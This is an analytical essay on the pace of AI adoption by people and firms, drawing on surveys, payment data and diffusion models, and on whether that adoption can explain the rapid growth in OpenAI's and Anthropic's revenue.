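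Where mistakes are dangerous, a technology can go unused long after it works. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, even though the drawbacks of not replacing it have become obvious. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues found a similar lag among about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still ran on simple formulas that are decades old, and modern machine learning was rare.

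"AI as Normal Technology" argues that there is good reason to be cautious about adopting AI where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool scored well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was in effect relying on doctors who already suspected sepsis.

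The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique of an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the idea that worries about safety will keep people from using advanced AI for decades. Doctors are a test of this because their errors can kill, and an American Medical Association survey found that most of them already use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this includes tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. The critique still has a point about revenue, because hospitals pay for transcription whether or not regulators allow models to diagnose patients.

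Outside regulated fields, the concern firms raise most often is reliability, which Narayanan's team has tried to measure separately from ability. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) with 70% accuracy might always succeed on 70% of tasks, so a firm can give it those tasks and have people do the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, which makes it close to useless without supervision. Both agents would get the same score on ordinary tests. The team therefore measured how consistent an agent is, how well it handles small changes in its environment, whether it can tell when it has failed, and whether its failures are recoverable. Across models released by three leading companies over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

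Most firms would rather have an employee check an AI agent's work, because somebody is liable if an unsupervised agent deletes a customer database. Narayanan argues that for now an agent can be general-purpose, automated or trusted with high stakes, but not all three. Human checking keeps the cost of using AI high and limits a firm to as much output as its staff can review.

Better performance may not lead to quick adoption either. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet resistance although they are safer than human drivers. They also note that AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials will still take years. They add that people too often end the discussion there, when governments could look for ways to make trials faster. Narayanan puts an ordinary trial programme at 10 to 15 years.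 Amodei's example of the COVID vaccine, which reached the public in a year and a half, suggests how much an institution can speed up when it has to.

### Is "diffusion" an excuse?

Patel told Amodei he suspects that people often blame slow adoption when a model actually lacks the ability to do a job. He argued that AI should be easier for a firm to take on than a new employee. It can read the company's messages and files in minutes, its copies can share what they know, and a firm that has vetted one copy can add as many more as it likes without worrying about a bad hire. Recruiting people is far more of a hassle, but firms do it, and pay workers more than $50 trillion a year worldwide, because people are useful. If models were as useful, firms would be buying much more AI than they are.

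Patel also had evidence from his own business. He has tried for years to build AI tools for simple text jobs, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. The models might do a seven-out-of-ten job, but he can't coach them over months as he would an employee, so he still hires people. He has no procurement department or security review to get past, so slow institutions can't be stopping him.

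Amodei agreed that current models fall short of human-level ability, but argued that adoption is delayed even where the product works. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, takes almost no effort to set up, and a developer at a large company has no reason to start later than one at a startup. Large companies still start many months later. The legal department has to approve the tool, which must also pass security and compliance checks. Executives who don't work closely with the technology have to decide that spending, say, $50 million makes sense, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get access. Even so, many large companies wanted the tool so much that they were cutting corners in their usual purchasing process, and they were moving much faster than when Anthropic tried to sell them plain access to its models.

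This example is strong because both buyers use the same product. A gap between a bank and a startup therefore can't come from what the model is able to do, unless the bank's older and larger codebase is harder to work on. But the gap is only months, far short of the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Patel's comparison with hiring has a weakness too. Firms employ people with the help of contracts, references, employment law and experienced managers, all of which took generations to develop. Little of this exists for AI agents, so the first firms to employ them on a large scale have to invent it. This would slow the adoption of even a model as good as a person, though probably not by decades, since the gains from solving it would be so large.

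Economy-wide statistics can't settle the argument. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, note that the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of AI's effect on jobs because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even some jobs that looked vulnerable were growing. These conditions fit both slow diffusion and Patel's view that the models can't yet do the work.

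### Which obstacles would better models remove?

Better models would remove much of the technical difficulty. Firms run on old programs that were not designed to work with AI, and connecting them takes time. A model that can operate a computer through the screen, as an employee does, needs no special connection. Amodei thought that models' weakness at using computers was holding back deployment, and said that Anthropic's models had gone from about 15% to between 65% and 70% on OSWorld, a test of this skill, in a little over a year. Models that learned on the job would resolve Patel's complaint, and more reliable ones would need less checking. Narayanan's figures suggest that reliability improves more slowly than ability, so the need for checking may outlast the other obstacles.

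Approval, liability and clinical trials depend much less on the model. An AI system can fill in the security questionnaire, but a company officer still has to accept the risk, and a trial has to follow patients for as long as the disease takes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an AI that could improve its own design would not overcome such limits. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

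The redesign of work is somewhere in between. A capable model could propose a new way to run a claims department and simulate the results, which a motor could not do for a mill owner, but managers would still have to choose the new design and staff would have to change what they do. New companies can avoid redesigning existing work by organising themselves around AI from the start. If they take customers from older rivals, AI use across the industry rises even if the older firms do not change.

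Narayanan also argues that firms would keep clearing these barriers over a couple of decades even if models stopped improving today, because most of the economic value of existing AI is still unused. This would increase total AI sales, but much of the money would come too late to pay for the next model.

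## How fast are people and firms taking up AI?

Estimates of AI use in 2026 range from about a quarter of American firms to nearly nine in ten organisations worldwide. They measure different things, and few measure how much customers pay, which matters most for reinvestment.

### Individuals

Since August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed American adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter about generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. In the first survey, 39% of more than 5,000 respondents had used it, and 28% of those with jobs used it at work, according to NBER's summary, *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024).

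Overall use in that quarter is higher in the survey's current series, at 44.6%, so it's safer not to mix the two sets of figures. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows that the share reached 61.8% by the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, use on the job among employed adults rose from 33.3% to 45.2%, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Both shares rose about ten percentage points in the latest year.

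The figure includes anyone who uses generative AI, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as much as a programmer who uses it all day. A stricter test gives a lower figure. Nearly four in ten employed adults had used AI for work in the past week, according to Dror Poleg, a writer who tracks the same survey.

### Firms

The U.S. Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to a new group of about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and roughly 20,000 reply. The share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

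In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau changed its question from whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounting. The share of firms using AI jumped to 17.3%. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rise to 19.8% in early May 2026, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports 24.6% in early October. About a third of the rise since 2023 came from the new wording, but firms do seem to have adopted AI faster over the summer of 2026 than in the months before.

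Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with fewer than five. Willison also recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo in which adoption by large firms appeared to be falling. A year later it was clearly higher, so a few months of this survey are weak evidence of a trend. The next results will be even harder to interpret, because on 19 October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

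### Why the figures differ

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys taken within a few weeks of each other.

| Survey, late 2025 | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey of firms | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey of adults | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
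| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Workforce at firms that use large language models | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Workforce at firms that use any AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the biggest cause of the differences is that the surveys count different units. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% counted by firm and 56% weighted by employment.

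Weighting can't explain the whole gap, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census survey's AI supplement, puts adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment, which is still far below the executives' 78%. Allen suggests other causes. Respondents to the Census survey may think it asks only about substantial use, since its older question did. About a tenth of respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. Senior executives may also feel pressure to say that their firm does.

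Payment records avoid some of these problems. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, counts a firm as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. In October 2026, 56.8% of its customers did, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Ramp has data on more than 70,000 American businesses, but many are in technology and finance and probably adopt early. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, describes Ramp's September figure as "more than half of all businesses". That is too broad, because Ramp only has data on its own customers.

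Ramp's count can also be too low. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, acknowledged in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the data probably miss firms that get Google's Gemini models at no extra cost in their office software. But a payment doesn't show that anybody used the product, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*.

The figure of nearly nine in ten comes from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which Benaich also examines. McKinsey asked 1,719 people in 97 countries whether their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. More than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, where someone almost certainly uses AI regularly.

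### How deeply do adopters use AI?

In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% used it daily, according to Allen. Three quarters of the workers who used AI in the August 2024 survey spent an hour or less on it on the days they used it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

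Some workers in most occupations use AI, but it is not the usual way to do most tasks. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The share of workers using it is at least half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of job tasks. Among firms that have adopted AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

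Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to measure how deeply companies use AI from the annual reports that large companies must file with the US securities regulator. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 to 5 based on the paragraphs that mention AI. A 1 means no sign of current use, a 3 means AI is part of specific products or processes, a 4 means the company uses AI in production and expects a financial result, and a 5 means AI is central to the company's strategy and runs through its operations. The researchers checked samples of the scores by hand, and their 2025 industry averages had a correlation of 0.87 with Ramp's payment data.

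In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, while only 5% had scored 4 or 5 in 2022. Technology companies made up two thirds of the deepest adopters but only 76 of the roughly 500 companies in the index. Among software companies, 70% scored 5, while no bank, insurer or utility did. Most banks scored 3.

These scores are a poor guide to what companies pay AI suppliers. Meta scored 5 partly because AI chooses the posts and advertisements its users see, but Meta builds those systems itself. Companies also write annual reports for investors, and although the law forbids false statements, they still choose what to emphasise.

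Yu and colleagues found no significant link between deeper adoption and revenue per employee. Profit margins did show something like the productivity J-curve. Among technology companies, they averaged 14.4% at level 1, 12.4% at level 3 and 17.4% at level 5. These averages compare different companies at different stages, so they can't show that AI adoption lowered profits and then raised them. Profitable companies may find it easier to adopt AI.

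### Differences between countries

AI has had little adoption lag because companies can offer a chatbot in most countries at launch, but its use still varies widely between countries. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) estimates from website traffic that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Comin and Mestieri found a similar gap in the use of older technologies.

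The World Bank paper by Liu and colleagues covers the 60 most visited generative AI websites. It leaves out companies that connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface), so its data mostly describe consumers. Its coverage of China is also weak.

Anthropic publishes a similar measure for Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.57, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Because the index covers only Claude, a country whose residents prefer ChatGPT would score low however much they used AI. It does agree with the World Bank's estimate about which countries use AI most, and these are also the countries whose customers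 can afford to pay for it.

### Is AI the fastest-adopted technology?

The usual evidence that people are taking up AI quickly is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* makes a more careful case. It fits trends to the spread of household technologies in the United States, such as electricity and microwave ovens, and extends them to 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release. On those trends, a product released that year would have taken about eight years to reach 10% of the population and ten and a half to reach 30%. The paper estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its release, and that 30% did about six months later.

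AI is still well ahead of the trend even if the count starts two years earlier, with GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT. The comparison with computers also starts from the date a mass-market product went on sale. Bick, Blandin and Deming count from the IBM PC of 1981, although Fink and colleagues date the personal computer to 1973.

The larger problem with comparing ChatGPT to older technologies such as the microwave is that households had to buy those. ChatGPT was free and ran on computers and phones that its users already owned, so it spread more like other apps. Epoch AI notes that the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads may have reached 100 million people even faster.

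Generative AI's adoption looks less exceptional at work than overall. According to the NBER summary, overall use two years after ChatGPT's release was nearly double that of personal computers three years after the IBM PC. At those points, 28% of employees used AI at work and 25% used a PC. AI's lead at work was small given how much easier it was to adopt, since an employee in 2024 could open a browser, whereas an employer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine for each desk.

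The evidence suggests that generative AI reached more people in its first few years than almost any earlier technology did. But its users have spent much less on it than early computer buyers spent on computers. For reinvestment in larger models, that spending matters more than the number of users.

### Fitting diffusion curves to AI

The ceiling on AI adoption is hard to estimate from Bick and colleagues' data because curves with different ceilings fit the data closely. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through their first and latest figures for overall use has a slope of about 0.40 a year, so adoption takes 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 75% through the same two points has a slope of 0.66 and takes 6.6 years, close to Van den Bulte's 6.9 years for a household product of 1980. Both curves are within 2.5 percentage points of the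 figure for every quarter in between. The first predicts that 89% of adults will be using AI by spring 2030, and the second predicts 74%.

The early data don't look like an average Bass curve. Assuming everyone eventually adopts AI, non-users took it up at a rate of about 35% a year between ChatGPT's release and mid-2024, and about 21% a year after that. The average for past products at launch is 3%. In the Bass model this rate can only rise, but here it fell. Either the share of people who will ever adopt AI is nearer 70% than 100%, or the keenest people signed up at once and those who remain are harder to persuade. Data on the share of users alone can't distinguish these explanations.

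Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, fitted Gompertz curves to the growth of language models, mobile phones, personal computers, broadband and electric vehicles. They concluded that language models grew very fast without the usual slow start, with a growth constant of 1.31.

For each year from 2020 to 2024, the researchers added up the speakers of every language for which someone had released an open conversational model. When a developer releases a model that handles Hindi, the total rises by hundreds of millions, whether or not any of those people have tried it. The curve therefore shows how quickly developers supplied models, which depends on the languages they chose, and not how many people used them.

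To compare technologies from different periods, Occhini and colleagues measured time in standard deviations of each technology's own record, so the growth constant is also not a yearly rate. Five yearly observations have a standard deviation of about 1.4 years, which makes 1.31 roughly 0.93 a year. A technology with a 30-year record and the same constant would grow at only 0.15 a year. The method can show that two curves have different shapes, but not which technology spread faster in calendar time.

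Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to Ramp's payment data in 2025, when nearly 40% of businesses were paying for AI, and projected that about 80% would be by 2028. The researchers call the fit naive, but it is at least based on paying customers.

### Which measure matters for revenue?

The number of users can grow for a long time without adding much to the number of paying customers or to what each one spends. Between January 2024 and April 2025, ChatGPT's users grew about 4.5-fold, from 110 million to 500 million. Its paying subscribers grew 3.3-fold, from 6 million to 20 million, so the paying share fell from 5.5% to 4%. Consumers still get a lot from the free versions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to Americans beyond what they paid for it, but none of that value becomes revenue for the companies that train the models.

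Growth in AI use also depends on how often people use a product. Liu and colleagues split the growth of ChatGPT's traffic in the year to April 2025 into a 42% rise in users and a 50% rise in visits per user. Together these increased visits 2.13-fold. Most of the visits added by more frequent use were also free.

Firms' spending on AI varies far more than their use of it. The median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, according to Kharazian. Firms in the top 10% spent $801, and those in the top 1% spent $10,200. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of these are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies.

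A simplified example shows what this does to growth. Take 100 firms of equal size, and suppose that one spends $10,200 per employee each month, nine spend $801 and ninety spend $16.32. The single top firm provides 54% of the revenue and the ninety ordinary firms together provide 8%. If a 101st firm adopted AI and spent as little as those ninety, revenue would rise by less than 0.1%. If one of the ninety started spending like the top tenth, it would rise by about 4%. (The real concentration is higher, probably because some firms in the top 1% spend far more than the median for that group.)

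Ramp has moved from counting adopters to tracking spending per employee. Its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* justifies the change by arguing that nearly every business will soon use AI. That looks premature when Ramp's own adoption figure is below 60%, but spending per employee is still the better measure for judging revenue. In August 2026, for example, the share of firms paying Anthropic rose slightly while monthly spending per employee in the top 1% fell by 9.7%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. A count of adopters would have missed the fall. The fall was brief and may have been partly due to engineers' holidays, since by October the top 1% were spending much more than before.

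More use doesn't always mean more spending, because prices are falling. AI companies charge many business customers by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Ramp's average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, and Kharazian reports a further 21% drop in a month. AI spending rose only 1.65% in October. If the last two figures cover roughly the same purchases, firms bought nearly 30% more tokens for almost the same money. Appel and colleagues found in 2025 that businesses using Claude through the API were not very sensitive to price, but Ramp has since heard from firms that make cheaper models the default for their staff.

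The mix of departments spending on AI is also starting to change. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, a smaller share than in the summer, while customer service and support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian doubts that support work will bring in as much money as coding has, because cheaper and faster models can handle much of it.

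Most of this use still depends on people being at work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use is steady from Monday to Friday and drops sharply at weekends, much like their other card spending. If agents were working around the clock without supervision, the weekend drop should be smaller. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of business use through the API consisted of handing over whole tasks. This is consistent with the weekend drop, because employees can hand over tasks during working hours, and automated software may have less work at weekends, when there are fewer invoices to process, for example. The need for human checking probably still limits what firms spend on AI.

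## Can an adoption curve explain how fast AI revenue is growing?

OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on selling AI models, and together they take in roughly half of what the world spends on generative AI. Their revenue is the best available measure of what customers are willing to pay. You and Bye combine the two companies' revenue because Anthropic spent much of the period catching up with the larger OpenAI. They find that combined run-rate revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

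| Run-rate revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $50 billion | $71 billion | $121 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion |

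Two entries are less exact than the rest. Anthropic's August figure dates from the end of July. OpenAI's October figure is an interpolation between the end of September and the end of November, when its run rate was about $50 billion both times, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in 2025 and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026, but growth in the combined total has slowed since the summer. The total grew at a pace of about sevenfold a year from the start of 2026 to August, then 2.5-fold to threefold a year from August to October, close to the tripling of 2024.

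### Why do the reported figures disagree?

At the end of September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at almost $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected it to $50 billion. Both figures covered the same sales, counted differently. If a customer pays $100 for an Anthropic model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company controls the relationship with the customer. OpenAI's investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, so someone "grossed up" the $50 billion by Anthropic's method, and the result reached the press without that explanation.

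By Anthropic's method, the two companies were almost level at the end of September, at about $70 billion and $71 billion. By each company's own method, Anthropic was 42% ahead. In October, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected a $70 billion run rate by the end of the year, presumably calculated by its own method rather than Anthropic's.

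Run rates also look inconsistent with annual accounts when a company grows quickly. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but booked nearly $4.6 billion that year. If a run rate rises from *A* to *B* over a year at a constant percentage rate, the revenue booked in that year is

(*B* − *A*) / ln(*B*/*A*).

With *A* = $1 billion and *B* = $9 billion, this comes to $3.6 billion. Linear growth would give $5 billion. Anthropic's actual figure lies between the two, so it is not suspicious.

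Leaked figures introduce smaller errors. Before the company filed its third-quarter results, Bloomberg reported Anthropic's revenue as $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz used. The filed figure was $16.96 billion. The filed run rate is less reliable than the filed revenue. Ehsan notes that nobody outside Anthropic has verified the run rate, and that it can swing with holidays and include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds breaking its usage policies.

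These problems make comparisons between the companies unreliable, but they are too small to change the overall growth. OpenAI booked $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, an annual rate of $40 billion, which is close to the run rate of just over $40 billion that You and Bye give for August.

### Has any company grown this fast before?

In late 2025 Epoch AI searched the past fifty years for American companies with comparable growth. It found four that went from under $1 billion of revenue to over $10 billion in three years: Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Only Google later reached $100 billion, and the other three had not passed $40 billion.

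Seven US companies went from about $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within ten years. Tesla and Meta took seven years; Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. Their median growth over that period was 1.3-fold a year. Outside the United States, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took five years.

Even fewer companies have more than doubled their revenue in one year from a base above $10 billion. Epoch AI found that Nvidia had done it twice, selling the chips that AI companies buy. Gilead Sciences did it in 2014 with a new drug for hepatitis C, and Cheniere did it in 2022 when gas prices spiked. Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere then fell over the following two years.

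The search may have missed some cases, because Epoch AI's researcher had no full database of company revenues and relied largely on chatbots, with some checking by hand. But the gap is so wide that a few missing cases would hardly matter. Anthropic's run rate went from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months. Even if its revenue stayed at the October rate through December, Anthropic would book about $53 billion in 2026, up from $4.6 billion in 2025.

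A company can more than double its already large sales, as Gilead did, when it has one very good product that a group of customers all want at once. That growth ends when the company has served them. Anthropic could face the same limit, because its sales depend heavily on programmers.

### How did the forecasts do?

The best-known forecast of AI revenue comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems come to automate AI research. The scenario's supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), starts from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. It assumes that growth will slow only gradually because AI agents will attract high-paying subscribers, and projects that the leading company's revenue will be $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027.

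Dean's forecast for 2025 was very close to the $13 billion that OpenAI expected to make. The forecast for 2026 falls between the two companies' likely revenues, which will be about $35 billion for OpenAI and $53 billion for Anthropic if both hold their latest run rates through December. Dean also expected the leader, illustrated by OpenAI, to reach a run rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic turned out to lead and reached that rate between May and July, at least five months earlier than forecast. Dean's reasoning holds up as well as the numbers do, because coding agents did supply much of the growth.

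OpenAI's long-range projections have so far been too low. In the third quarter of 2025, it projected that revenue would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, 2-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, reaching $100 billion. That implied about $30 billion for 2026, and $35 billion now looks likely. Epoch AI judged the 2028 target improbable at the time, based on historical precedent. Meeting that target now requires growth of about 1.7-fold a year. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports a later forecast that requires about the same growth rate.

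In December 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that the company's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was perhaps the most likely outcome, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, with revenue of $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion. Partner sales can't explain the whole lead, because raising OpenAI's figure by 40%, the difference between its two run rates in September, gives only $9.4 billion.

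The most recent forecast is the clearest miss. If OpenAI's run rate had grown at a constant percentage rate from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December, it would have reached $62.6 billion by the end of November. It was about $50 billion, 20% lower. Landymore reports that OpenAI also fell 20% short of its own hopes.

A simple trend line shows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) fitted growth of 3.2-fold a year to OpenAI's run rate up to August 2025, when it was $13 billion. Extending that line without adjustment gives $50.5 billion for the end of September 2026, close to the actual figure of about $50 billion. For the end of November the line gives $61 billion, and the actual run rate was 18% lower. The trend held for 14 months after the data ended and failed in the next two, and nothing in the earlier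 data indicated when it would fail.

### More customers, more use or higher prices?

Published figures are enough to roughly divide revenue growth into changes in the number of paying customers, use per customer and the price of that use. The relative contributions of these three factors have changed over time.

In 2024 and early 2025 OpenAI's revenue grew mostly because it added customers. Its paying subscribers multiplied 3.3-fold in the 15 months to April 2025. Its revenue was growing 3.2-fold a year, which would be about 4.3-fold over the same 15 months. Revenue per subscriber therefore rose only about 1.3-fold, and part of that rise came from businesses using the models through an API. ChatGPT subscriptions still provided about three quarters of OpenAI's revenue in late 2025.

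In 2026 the balance reversed. The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% between November 2025 and October 2026 in the Census Bureau's survey, a factor of 1.4. The two companies' combined run rate grew 4.4-fold in about the same time. Spending per adopter must therefore have roughly tripled. The price of a token fell by about 40% between March and September in Ramp's data on business payments. If that is a fair measure of prices for the whole period, the split is roughly

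1.4 (adopters) × 5.3 (use per adopter) × 0.59 (price) = 4.4.

The middle number is the least certain, because an error in any of the other three changes it. The Census Bureau counts American firms, while OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to consumers and foreign companies. The average price in Ramp's data fell partly because firms switched to cheaper models, so the price of any one model fell less. But adoption was growing even more slowly among individuals than among firms, and no plausible correction would make new adopters the main source of revenue growth.

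Anthropic's list of large customers shows the same thing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives three counts from the company's filing for the 12 months to September.

| Revenue from the customer over 12 months | Number of customers | Least they can have paid in total |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million | about 10,000 | $1 billion |
| $1 million to $10 million | about 1,650 | $1.65 billion |
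| $10 million or more | about 250 | $2.5 billion |

The number of customers falls only six- to eightfold with each tenfold increase in spending, so the higher-spending groups bring in more money than the lower ones, and the 250 largest customers probably bring in the most. More than 11,900 customers now pay at least $100,000, up from just over 950 a year earlier. This twelvefold rise almost matches the growth in Anthropic's quarterly revenue, but it doesn't show that the number of adopters grew twelvefold, because a firm that raises its spending from $50,000 to $150,000 joins the group without being a new customer.

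### Why one diffusion curve cannot do it

The Bass model was built for products that people buy once. A refrigerator maker earns money when a household adopts, and then waits years for a replacement. AI customers pay every month, so if each spends a constant amount, revenue is proportional to the total number of adopters, which is the fraction *F* of the ceiling reached so far. The growth rate of that total comes from dividing the Bass equation by *F*:

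(1/*F*) × d*F*/d*t* = (1 − *F*)(*p*/*F* + *q*).

As *F* rises, the first bracket shrinks because fewer people are left to adopt. The second shrinks because the people who adopt on their own (*p*) add proportionally less to a growing total. Their product, the percentage growth of a Bass curve, therefore falls from the start, whatever the values of *p* and *q*. The percentage growth of logistic and Gompertz curves also falls from the start.

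Combined AI revenue tripled, then more than quadrupled, then grew faster still for half a year. A single adoption curve cannot produce that acceleration if each adopter spends a constant amount. With the average coefficients for past products (*p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38), the number of adopters grows about 6.5-fold between the end of the first year and the end of the fourth. Combined revenue grew about sixtyfold, from roughly $2 billion, in the 34 months to October 2026, so the remaining factor of nine or ten has to come from higher spending per customer.

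An adoption curve can describe part of the growth in AI revenue. It fits the number of people and firms using AI reasonably well, and growth in that number is slowing as expected. But it doesn't explain why a firm that already had AI in 2025 paid several times as much for it in 2026. The firm may still have been learning how to use what it had bought, or the product may have become able to do more.

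### Does each capability step start a new curve?

Norton and Bass's 1987 model of successive product generations allows for the second possibility. Let the first generation have ceiling *M*₁ and adoption fraction *F*₁, and the second *M*₂ and *F*₂, with *F*₂ starting from zero when the second generation goes on sale. Sales of the two are

*S*₁ = *M*₁*F*₁(1 − *F*₂)

*S*₂ = *F*₂(*M*₂ + *M*₁*F*₁).

The first line is the old product's ordinary curve, less the users who have moved on. The second line has two sources of demand: the new market that only the better product could reach (*M*₂) and the users taken from the old one (*M*₁*F*₁). The two lines add up to *M*₁*F*₁ + *M*₂*F*₂, so an upgrade adds to the total only as far as it opens a new market. A model that does the same jobs slightly better takes customers from its predecessor and leaves the total unchanged, unless they pay more for it.

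If a new generation of AI arrives every year, and each one spreads along the average Bass curve and opens a new market three times as large as the last, total revenue triples annually after a few years. This is because each year's set of curves is the previous year's set multiplied by three. The tripling comes entirely from the growth in new markets, so adoption speed doesn't affect it.

Faster adoption raises the level of revenue. With the average adoption curve, revenue one year after the latest launch is only about 6% of what all the models released so far could eventually earn. If every generation spreads twice as fast, it is about 17%. Revenue is then 2.6 times as high at every date. If revenue triples each year, each scale-up becomes affordable about ten months sooner, but the interval between scale-ups stays the same.

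In this example, new generations of models arrive faster than customers can adopt them, so most of the market for existing models is always untapped. You and Bye expect something similar of real AI. They think AI will still become a trillion-dollar industry through diffusion alone if combined revenue passes $300 billion in the next year and progress then stops in August 2027. In the faster version of the example, $300 billion would eventually grow to about $1.8 trillion.

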